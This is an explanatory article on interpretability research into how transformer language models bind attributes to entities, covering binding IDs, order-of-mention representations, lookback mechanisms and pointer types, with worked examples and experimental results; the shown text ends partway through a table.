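# How language models bind attributes to entities, and why binding failures matter

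## What is binding, and how can it go wrong?

Binding is the representation of which property belongs to which thing. A language model needs it whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind, such as two people, two files or two AI agents (language models that use tools to read files and run commands over many steps). For example, a passage might say: *The build agent deleted the old logs on the payments server. The review agent restored the database on the payments server.* Swapping the agents produces a passage with the same words, but now the review agent deleted the logs and the build agent restored the database. If the first version is true, the second is false, and anyone who relies on the second to find out about the missing logs will question the wrong agent.

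An entity here is anything a text refers to and can describe in several ways, such as a person, an object, a file or an agent. An attribute is whatever the text assigns to an entity, such as a property, a possession, a location or an action. Binding an attribute to an entity means representing that it belongs to that entity and not to another one in the same text. Entity tracking means keeping bindings correct as the text changes them, for example when a server goes down and comes back up.

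Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested binding with passages that pair *n* entities with *n* attributes, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked about each entity in turn. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to recall that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and keep track of which country goes with Bob. It learned the capital in training and stores it in its weights, the numbers that training fixes. Bob's pairing with Thailand is new, and the weights do not change while the model reads, so the pairing must be held in the temporary numbers that the model computes for the passage. Either ability can fail without the other. Answering "Paris" for Bob would be a binding error, because the model has matched him with Alice's country, while "Chiang Mai" would be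 an error of recall, because that city is in Thailand but is not its capital.

Binding also differs from working out what a pronoun refers to. In "the build agent messaged the review agent before it deleted the logs", a reader must decide which agent "it" is. The payments passage has no pronoun to resolve, but a reader can still mix up the agents. A misread pronoun may lead to the same wrong answer as a binding error, which is a good reason for a test of binding to name every entity outright.

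If *n* entities each have a different one of *n* attributes, there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 possible pairings, because the first entity can take any of *n* attributes, the second any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on. That is 2 pairings for two entities and 5,040 for seven. A reader who remembers both lists perfectly, but not the pairing, cannot rule out any of them. Such a reader will still answer a single question correctly one time in *n* by guessing. If the reader assigns all the attributes at random, using each once, the expected number of correct matches is exactly one, however long the lists, because each of the *n* entities has a 1/*n* chance of being matched correctly. One right answer about a long text is therefore weak evidence of binding.

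Careful tests set their guessing baseline at the score a model could reach without tracking every pairing. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight nouns, each with its own action word, and asked for the action that went with one of them. The actions came from a pool of 25, so blind guessing would succeed 4% of the time, but the researchers used a baseline of one in eight because a model that only detected which eight actions were present could reach that by guessing among them. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested sentences in which a single word had to carry pairings for two entities. A model that stored one pairing and guessed between two options for the other would score 75%, since it would get half the questions right from the stored pairing and half of the rest by luck. Large open models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 regularly got these sentences wrong,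 while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect on a control version that did not require one word to carry both pairings.

### Kinds of failure

A binding error joins an entity to an attribute that the text gives to a different entity. An example is writing "the build agent restored the database" when, in the text, another agent restored it. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), models asked to send an email called the correct tool but picked the wrong Alex. No model chose a wrong tool anywhere in the evaluation, so the errors were all in the choice of entity. When a request to delete an old launch plan matched several plans, models deleted a plausible one, which is perhaps less a mixed-up pairing than a failure to ask which plan was meant. The definition excludes invented attributes, which the text gives to nobody,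 such as "the build agent patched the firewall" when the text mentions no such patch.

An outdated-value error can occur with only one entity. Suppose the payments server was offline at noon and came back online at two. A model that describes the server as still offline at three has given it an attribute it no longer has.

In an omission, the model leaves out a pairing. For example, a model asked what the two agents did might mention the deletion but not the restored database. Every statement in that answer is true, so checking the statements one by one won't reveal the omission.

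In the remaining kind of failure, the model represents the correct binding internally but does not use it. From outside, this looks like any other binding error. Ravulapalli and colleagues took the trials that their models had answered wrongly and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states. On average across 14 open models, the classifier identified the correct action in about a third of those trials, compared with the one in eight expected from guessing. This matters for repair because such a model may only need help using the binding, whereas a model that never represented it needs the information again. Any of these failures can make an agent's report on its own work false or incomplete without any intent to deceive.

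### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each token has its own residual stream, which is a running sum. If a token's vector enters a layer as *x*, it leaves as *x* + *a* + *m*, where *a* is the output of the layer's attention part and *m* is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time. Because layers add to the sum instead of replacing it, a later layer can still use what an earlier one added. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

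Attention heads carry information from one token to another. At the current token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each earlier token. Where the match is strong, the head copies that token's value vector into the current stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the source position and moving its content as two separate jobs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MLPs often retrieve facts learned in training. So when a model is asked which agent restored the database, some head has to read from the right place in the passage, and something in the activations has to distinguish that place from the others.

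Attention heads in these models cannot read from later tokens. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) points out that in "Tim loves tea", no information about tea can therefore reach the token "Tim". A model can bind a pair only at the second member's token or a later one.

After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Researchers often track a logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus a competitor's. Here that could be the logit for "review" minus the logit for "build".

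### Probes and patching

A linear probe is a classifier that reads one piece of information out of activations. For each possible answer, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, then picks the answer with the highest sum. To probe for binding, a researcher runs a model on many passages like the one about the payments server, records the activation at the end of each question, fits the weights on some of the passages and tests them on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can read.

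A probe may detect something other than the information the researcher had in mind. It can score well by memorising word identities, for example. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, control tasks that assign random labels to words to measure how well a probe does by memorisation alone. For binding, a probe might detect only which actions the passage mentions, or which came last. Ravulapalli and colleagues checked for this by keeping the passage fixed and changing only the entity in the question. A probe that detected only which words were present would be right one time in eight. Their probe's predictions changed with the entity in the question, and its accuracy beat that baseline on 15 of 16 models.

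A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) fitted probes at eight stages in the training of six open Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. From the earliest stage, the probes read the target variable almost perfectly. But adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. This tested only one kind of push at one site, on tasks other than binding, and a model could be using the variable by another route. Ravulapalli and colleagues did raise accuracy with a push towards the answer their probe had read, so whether a model uses what a probe reads has to be tested case by case.

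Patching directly tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the activation at a chosen token and layer with a saved one. If the answer moves towards the answer for the first prompt, the saved activation carries information that helps determine which answer the model gives.

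The choice of prompts determines what activation patching locates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that register the language. To study binding, the obvious choice is to patch from the same passage with the agents swapped, which keeps the vocabulary constant. But the swap also changes the positions of the words, so researchers need further controls to tell an effect of pairing from an effect of position.

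The direction of copying matters too. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the other way tests whether the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that these tests can give different results. If the output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone has no effect. If either component is enough, breaking A alone does no harm. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to the method for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This simplification is risky because the activation may matter but have no effect unless another is restored with it. Real models also contain backup heads, which partly take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task.

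Combining the results of patching components one at a time may also fail to identify the right mechanism. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove for idealised connections that two rival mechanisms can give the same result for every single-component measurement but different results when two components change together. How much this matters in practice is less clear. When they changed an upstream head in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, a downstream head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

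Both methods need a model's internal numbers, which outside researchers can get only for models with published weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, studied nine such models, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Applying their findings to the commercial products that write most agents' reports requires an inference, though a reasonable one.

### The problem before language models

Psychologists met the binding problem in human vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register colours and shapes separately and all at once, and that focused attention then joins the features at one location into an object. Without attention the features may combine wrongly, so that someone shown a red triangle and a blue square reports a blue triangle. Treisman and Gelade called these mistakes illusory conjunctions. In one of their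 experiments six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, and each extra letter on the card added about 60 milliseconds to the search, as if they were checking the combinations one by one. When the target was simply anything blue or any S, an extra letter added about 3 milliseconds to finding it. The explanation is still in dispute: *Demystifying visual awareness* puts at least some illusory conjunctions down to the complexity of the task and not to a failure of attention to bind. (Attention in this theory is a human faculty, and attention heads are no evidence for or against it.)

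In 1988, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Fodor and Pylyshyn, used the same difficulty to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. It would represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" with the same set: John-agent, Bill-agent, loves, hates, Mary-patient and Sally-patient. Adding a separate feature for every combination, such as "agent of loving Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs, but the number of features would grow to something like the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thought requires symbols with parts and a grammar, and that a network could supply these only by serving as the hardware for a symbolic machine.

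*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) began as a reply to them. Smolensky proposed binding two vectors by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, and storing several bindings by adding the resulting grids. Suppose the build agent is (1, 0), the review agent is (0, 1), "deleted" is (2, 1) and "restored" is (1, 3). Adding the two action vectors gives (3, 4) regardless of which agent did which action. With the grids, the order of the rows shows who did what. If the build agent deleted and the review agent restored, the summed grid has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and if they swapped actions, the rows swap too. Multiplying the first of these grids by the build agent's vector, (1, 0), returns its first row, "deleted". Recovery is exact as long as no agent's vector is a combination of the others. Once there are too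 many agents for that to hold, the stored pairs start to interfere with one another and the answers gradually become less accurate.

Training may produce something close to such grids in modern transformers, though nobody builds them in. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted tensor products to the activations at the full stop after sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The fit captured more than 60% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each of those sentences has one subject and one object, so grammatical role is enough to distinguish the two people. In the payments passage both agents are subjects, as John and Bill are in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, so a model needs some further marker for each pair to tell them apart.

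## How does a model mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

Feng and Steinhardt began this line of work by proposing that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same internal label, which they called a binding ID. In their passage about Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, "Alice" and "France" would carry one label, and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with the same label as "Bob".

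Attention heads cannot read from later tokens, so the activation at "Alice" can't contain the country, which appears a few words later. The model can still link the two by putting the same label on the activations at "Alice" and "France."

### The binding ID hypothesis

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. As the model reads, it assigns each pair an ID, *k*, that does not depend on the words in the pair. Counting from zero, Alice and France get ID 0, while Bob and Thailand get ID 1.
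2. The activation at each name encodes both the name and its pair's ID.
3. The activation at each country encodes both the country and its pair's ID.
4. When a question names Alice, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches hers.

Feng and Steinhardt added that nothing else in these activations affects the answer, which makes the hypothesis easy to test. If a researcher replaces the activation at "France" with one that encodes Italy and the same ID, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt called this property factorizability. They also predicted position independence, where the answers stay the same if a researcher moves the activations to other positions without altering them.

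They ran most of their tests on LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta, using passages with two people and two countries. They patched a token's activations at every layer at once. For names, they also patched the next token, because it held binding information too. While patching a token, they held the activations at later tokens in the passage fixed so that the change could not spread through the passage before reaching the question.

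### Testing factorizability and position independence

To test factorizability, the researchers ran the model on a second passage with different people and countries and copied activations from it into the first. Suppose the second passage begins with Carol in the capital of Italy. When they copied only the country's activation, the model placed Alice in the new country's capital and still answered correctly about Bob. When they also copied the name's activation, the model answered correctly about Carol. Asked about Alice, whose name they had overwritten, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate answers. The information about each name or country is therefore stored largely at its own token.

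The position test is possible because LLaMA applies position information when attention compares queries with keys, instead of storing it in the residual stream. Researchers can therefore change a token's apparent position without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the positions of the two names in small steps until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries. A model that matched names to countries by their current positions should have switched its answers. Moving the names had almost no effect, and moving the countries had a small one.

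The small effect favoured whichever country now came later in the passage, regardless of who the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treated it as a general bias towards recent tokens and corrected for it in their scoring. They subtracted each answer's median log probability across questions from its log probability on each question, then counted how often the right answer scored higher than the others from the passage. A model that guesses between two answers scores 0.5 on this measure.

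### Swapping the IDs

Feng and Steinhardt then proposed that the model attaches an ID by simple addition. If *e* is an entity, *a* is its attribute and *k* is their binding ID, then

- the entity's activation is *f*<sub>E</sub>(*e*) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(*k*), and
- the attribute's activation is *f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(*k*).

The *f* vectors represent the words and the *b* vectors represent the ID. The two *b* vectors for a pair need not be identical, as long as the model can match them. Smolensky needed multiplication because he stored all the pairs in one sum, and addition alone would not have preserved which vectors belonged together. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so adding a *b* vector to each is enough.

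A toy example shows how this lets a researcher swap the pairings. Let the word vectors be (3, 0) for Alice, (5, 0) for Bob, (7, 0) for France and (9, 0) for Thailand. Alice and France share ID 0, which is (0, 1), and Bob and Thailand share ID 1, which is (0, 2). Each activation is the sum of a word vector and an ID, so its second number shows which pair the token belongs to. Adding the difference between the IDs, (0, 1), to France's activation and subtracting it from Thailand's exchanges the countries' IDs, which pairs Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Exchanging the names' IDs as well restores the original pairings.

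| Token | Original | Countries' IDs swapped | Both sides' IDs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Bob | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | (5, 1) |
| France | (7, 1) | (7, 2) | (7, 2) |
| Thailand | (9, 2) | (9, 1) | (9, 1) |

In a real model each vector has thousands of numbers, and none is reserved for the ID. Researchers can't observe *b*<sub>A</sub>(0) or *b*<sub>A</sub>(1) directly, but they can estimate the difference between them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the first country and at the second over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. The countries varied from passage to passage, so their word vectors averaged out and left roughly *b*<sub>A</sub>(1) − *b*<sub>A</sub>(0). They estimated the difference for names in the same way.

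They then performed the swaps on LLaMA-30b and scored the answers against the original passage. As a control, they repeated the swaps with vectors of the same length but random directions.

| IDs swapped | Accuracy on first person | Accuracy on second person | Same test with random vectors (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98, 1.00 |
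| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97, 1.00 |

A score near zero means that the model almost always preferred the other person's city. If the edits had only confused it, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.5. The model still had to recall that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok, so the edits changed the pairing without impairing its recall of capitals. Accuracy also recovered after a double swap, which is further evidence that the edits did no general damage.

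The edited pairings also carried over into further reasoning, though the results were less clear-cut. In a harder task, given to the larger LLaMA-65b, the question stated which colour the resident of each of several cities liked, then asked for the favourite colour of a person in the passage. The unedited model's accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. Swapping one side lowered accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping both brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77.

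### The geometry of the IDs

To find out which vectors can serve as IDs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the two pairs' IDs in LLaMA-13b, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors, made by mixing ID differences measured in passages with three pairs. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two pairs received similar vectors, but was consistently high when the vectors were far apart, even for mixtures with negative weights, which lay well outside the range of the measured IDs. Random directions do not work as IDs, but almost any two points within the right subspace work if they are far enough apart.

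This suggests that binding errors could arise when a model gives two pairs IDs that are too close together. The model may then fail to match each attribute to its entity, even if it has represented every word correctly. The experiment artificially moved the IDs close together, so it does not show how often this happens with ordinary text.

The same geometry lets researchers read bindings out of a model. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used linear probes on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, to detect which names, countries, occupations and foods a passage mentioned. They then matched each country, occupation or food to the name with the most similar activation in the binding subspace. They built the method on simple template sentences about two people and tested it on short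 stories and Spanish translations. Its overlap with the true set of facts came within 10% of that achieved by prompting the model. The IDs therefore extend beyond template sentences, although the stories still had only two people.

### Other tasks and other models

If a model has a general system for binding, IDs from one task should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the ID differences from passages with three people and three countries, then added differences measured in the same capitals task or in other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with differences from the capitals task, 0.80 with those from a task about people and the fruits they like, and 0.71 with those from a task about coloured shapes. With random vectors, it was 0.31, close to the one in three expected from guessing.

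Differences from sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" did almost as well as the task's own, at 0.87. Both names come before both countries in these sentences, so the ID can't simply mark adjacent words. The weakest result, 0.47, came from short biographies in which the attribute was a whole sentence describing someone's work. The method edits only one token of the attribute, so it would miss information spread over many tokens.

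Swapping IDs also worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They took this as a sign that models can become easier to interpret as they grow, at least in this respect.

Small networks can also learn binding IDs if their training data require it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on arbitrary tokens in fresh pairings, with sequences structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". Swapping the IDs switched the answer in 100% of trials when the vocabulary was large, but in only 23% when it had five tokens. The rate also fell, to 44%, when every token in training was always an entity or always an attribute.

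Li and Webb got the same 100% from a network with no attention, so the transformer's design does not seem to produce the IDs. A more likely cause is variety in the training data. A network that sees few words can succeed by learning rules specific to those words, but such rules help little when the words and pairings keep changing. Ordinary text is far more varied than these sequences, which may be why models trained on it acquire a general labelling system without anyone building one in.

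### When a model binds directly

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which the model did not use binding IDs. The model had to classify a film review as positive or negative and answer with the letter for that label. The prompt listed the options before the review, for example "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive". They used Tulu-13b, which was further trained to follow instructions, because LLaMA-30b could not do the task.

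The researchers wrote a second prompt in which they swapped only the letters, so the options read "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". They then copied activations from the ends of these option lines into the first prompt. Copying only the activations at the last piece of each option word and the space after it switched the model's answers almost completely.

Binding IDs cannot explain this result. Both prompts listed the same option words in the same order, so the copied activations should have held the same words and IDs as the ones they replaced. The copied activations must also have contained the letter. Feng and Steinhardt called this direct binding, in which the model copies one member of a pair into the other's activation instead of labelling both.

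In the capitals task, the model could also have copied "Alice" into the activation at "France", but the test results are consistent with shared IDs instead. It isn't clear why a model uses one method or the other. A monitor that looks only for shared IDs could miss facts that the model has bound by direct copying.

### A direction for order of mention

The binding ID hypothesis does not specify what the labels consist of. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that they consist in large part of information about order. They used passages that place seven objects in seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M. Each passage ended with an incomplete sentence, such as "Box Z contains the", for the model to complete.

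Dai and colleagues collected the activations at the box's name in the prompt and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one of these directions sorted the boxes by their order in the passage. Boxes that came first were at one end, whatever their letters, followed by those that came second, and so on.

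They then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction. One step changed the answer from coffee to stone, and two steps changed it to map. Three steps should have produced coat, the next object in the passage, but the answer was still map. Dai and colleagues suggest that such repeats occur because each place in the order covers a stretch of the direction, so a step of fixed size may stay within one stretch or jump over the next. On average, each object's logit rose most when the number of steps matched its place in the list. They found similar results in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama fine-tuned on code.

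To separate order of mention from token position, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the passage, which moves every box to a later position without changing their order. Values along the direction were strongly correlated with the order of the boxes and almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler.

### Abstract labels or order of mention?

A binding ID could be an arbitrary tag that only marks an entity and an attribute as belonging together, or it could be a number that the model gives each pair in order of appearance. Feng and Steinhardt's passages can't be used to tell which, because the pair with ID 0 always comes first and the pair with ID 1 always comes second. Li and Webb's sequences have the same limitation.

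Position independence is compatible with numbering. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had computed them. If the model had already encoded "second" in Bob's activation as it read the passage, moving that activation would not erase the label. The test rules out matching by the tokens' current positions, but it leaves open whether the label came from the order of the pairs.

Later experiments varied order independently of other factors. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Zhou compared the model's activation at the end of a question with its average activation for questions about second facts, third facts and so on. The activation was closer to the average for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place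 in 99.2% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, and in 96.2% in both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models therefore seem to count facts rather than names or tokens.

Zhou also averaged the change in activation when the question switched from one fact to another, then added this average vector to the activations for questions about new lists of four facts. This moved the answer to the intended fact 84.1% of the time in Qwen, 53.9% in Gemma and 36.2% in Llama. Random vectors of the same length did so at most 0.01% of the time. Since the new lists had different names and foods, the average vector must have encoded a fact's position in the list rather than a particular answer.

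Models appear to learn this ordering during training. Zhou examined versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. After 5 billion tokens, switching the question from one person to another changed the activation in almost the same way regardless of whose fact came first, so the change seemed to depend on the name. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the order of the facts also reversed the change.

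When a text gives each entity several attributes, a model needs more than one number to mark each pair. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied passages such as one where a person was born in one city and lives in another. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the attributes formed a grid. One direction corresponded to the order in which the passage introduced the entities, and the other to the order in which it introduced the relations, such as "born in" or "lives in". When Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activation across the grid, the model favoured that attribute most strongly while the activation stayed within its own cell.

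They also shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities but left the first entity's sentence alone. The relations largely kept the numbers from their first appearance. If "born in" comes first for Alice, it keeps a similar place on the grid when it comes second for Bob. This ordering is more abstract than a count of words because it depends on when the text first introduces a relation, not on where the relation appears in a later sentence.

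Other results suggest that order is only part of the representation. Dai and colleagues (2024) rewrote the passages so that the objects and boxes were no longer related, for example by describing a bell and a box as scattered around. The order values of each object and its former box were still strongly correlated. Two things can therefore share a place in the order without belonging together, so the model needs further information to represent that the bell is in the box. The grid also partly reflects meaning, since attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", lie closer together on it. Zhou's order-based averages accounted for 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen but only 29% in Gemma.

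Feng and Steinhardt's experiment with mixed IDs also suggests that the model matches labels by similarity and does not require a valid place in the list. Mixtures with negative weights worked as long as they were far enough apart. They should have failed if a label had to be exactly "first" or "second" to work.

This evidence suggests that models usually derive the label from order of mention and then use it as a tag. The label does not depend on the words in the pair, but its value is not arbitrary, because it reflects that order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on such content-independent ordering as a common finding.

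The evidence linking the ordering direction to the ID vectors is indirect, and nobody has shown that they are the same thing. Feng and Steinhardt edited activations in the passage, whereas Zhou and the 2024 study by Dai and colleagues edited them in the question. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that they had inferred the change in binding IDs from the model's answers and had not observed it. Their grid is more direct evidence because it appears at the attributes within the passage.

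The difference matters for predicting errors, because places in an order have neighbours, whereas arbitrary tags could all be equally far apart. Zhou found that in lists of up to eight facts, the activations for later places were closer together, and that steering the model to a fact was harder when its place was close to another. Experiments with two or three pairs, like Feng and Steinhardt's, would hardly reveal this problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in longer lists, models supplement order with the partner's identity and a direct pointer to the answer. Order also becomes harder to use when a later sentence swaps two entities' attributes, because the first entity mentioned no longer goes with the first attribute. If models process records of agents' actions in the same way, they should be more likely to confuse agents in neighbouring entries than those at opposite ends of the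 record.

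## How does a model find the right partner when asked?

After labelling each pair, the model must use the labels to answer a question. It produces the answer at the last token of the prompt, but the fact it needs may be hundreds of tokens earlier. So an attention head operating near the end of the prompt must pick out the right earlier token and copy from it. The head finds the right partner if the dot product of its query vector *q* and the key vector *k*, written *q* · *k*, is largest at that partner's token. In programming terms, the query acts as a pointer and the key as an address. The pointer could contain a position in a list, a name or something else, and its content affects which mistakes the model is likely to make.

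### A chain of heads in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced this lookup through Llama-7B. Like Dai and colleagues, they placed seven objects in seven boxes and had the model complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They used path patching, which replaces only the signal that one head passes to another, and recorded how far the probability of the right object fell. Working backwards from the answer, they found 72 heads that form a chain:

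1. At the box's letter in the passage, some heads collect information about the surrounding phrase.
2. At the same letter in the final sentence, other heads read what the first heads collected.
3. Heads at the last token copy the result forward.
4. Further heads at the last token use it as a query to find the object, and copy the object into the answer.

To test whether these heads were enough, the researchers replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. The 72 heads alone scored 66%, the same as the whole model. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero, and guessing among the seven objects would score 14%.

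They then used patching to find out what passes along the chain. In a version shortened to three boxes, the original prompt has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. The other prompt has a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and the question is about Box C. If the heads in the middle of the chain carry the object, patching them from the other prompt should produce "computer". If they carry the object's place in the list, the answer should be "cross", the third object in the original prompt. About 70% of the heads in steps 2 and 3 carried the place. The object's identity entered only at step 4.

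The same chain was still there after further training. In Vicuna, a version of Llama-7B trained on conversations, the 72 heads kept 97% of the full model's accuracy. In two versions trained on arithmetic, they kept 88% and 89%. The arithmetic training had raised accuracy on the boxes from 66% to 82%, and Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-7B the same improvement by copying in the output of the step 4 heads from either arithmetic model. The training had apparently improved the existing lookup instead of building a new one.

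### The lookback mechanism

A year later, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) described a general pattern behind such lookups, which they called the lookback mechanism, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "second in the list". It stores one copy, the address, in the activation at an earlier token, beside content that may be needed later (the payload). It moves the other copy, the pointer, to a later token. There the pointer forms a query that matches the key formed by the address, and an attention head copies the payload to that token. The two copies need not be identical, as long as the head's weights turn them into vectors with a large dot product.

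Training might favour this arrangement because a model processes a passage before it receives the question. Leaving each fact in place with an address for finding it later is more efficient than carrying forward an answer to every possible question.

The researchers tested the idea with stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character did not see it filled. This requires binding together a character, a container and a drink.

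Llama-3-70B found the answer through two lookbacks in a row. The activation at each drink held an address, which gave the places of its character and container in the order of mention, and a payload, which gave the place of the drink. A question about Carla and the cup carried pointers to "second character" and "second container", which retrieved "second drink". The second lookback used that result as its pointer and retrieved the word "coffee".

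Patching showed that the activation at the last token holds a pointer to the drink before it holds the word. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and the cup held tea, then copied the last token's activation from that story into the original run. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". Carla's cup doesn't hold beer in either story, so the copied activation cannot have contained the name of the drink. It must have contained something like "first drink", which in the original story is beer. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then it had retrieved the word. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, all chosen because the model answered them correctly without patching.

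A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes what Bob should know about the cup. To find out how the model uses this sentence, Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a story where one character could see the other into a story where he could not. Patching the sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23, while patching the question did so only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. A lookback would produce this gap, since replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. The researchers think the payload here is the observed character's place in the order, but they cannot tell for certain from stories with only two characters.

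The small stories also limit what these experiments show about the pointer, because pointing to a place in the order is easy when there are only two places. Prakash and colleagues did cover a wide range of model sizes, running the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B as well.

### Three kinds of pointer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, in the conference slides *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, list this among the gaps in the earlier evidence, along with its reliance on a single task and on questions about the last item in each clause. For their study, published at the ICLR 2026 conference, they used lists of up to 20 groups, where a group is a set of entities bound together in one clause, such as Tim and tea in "Tim loves tea". They proposed that a model can look up an answer in three ways:

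- **Positional:** the pointer contains the group's place in the list. Asked what Tim loves, the model finds that Tim is in the fourth group and fetches the food from the fourth group.
- **Lexical:** the pointer contains the entity named in the question. The model fetches the food whose address contains "Tim".
- **Reflexive:** the pointer identifies the answer itself. It leads to "tea", the token it originally came from.

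A reflexive pointer, which points to the answer itself, is useful because attention only reaches earlier tokens. For "What does Tim love?", the lexical method works because "tea" comes after "Tim", so the activation at "tea" can hold "Tim" as an address. For "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim", which comes before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" cannot contain "tea". But the activation at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". When the question mentions tea, the model finds the earlier "tea" and follows its pointer to "Tim". Without this pointer, the model could answer such questions only by position.

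Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for the extra step by blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. On questions that need the reflexive route, they blocked attention from the entity in the question to its earlier mention and the token after that mention. Doing this only in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. On questions the model could answer by the lexical route, they blocked attention from the entity in the question to all the entities in the passage, at every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. A lexical pointer requires no information from the passage because the question already contains the name.

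### One patch, three answers

The three pointers normally lead to the same answer, so the output does not show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of passages in which a single patch makes each pointer lead to a different answer.

| Group | Original passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
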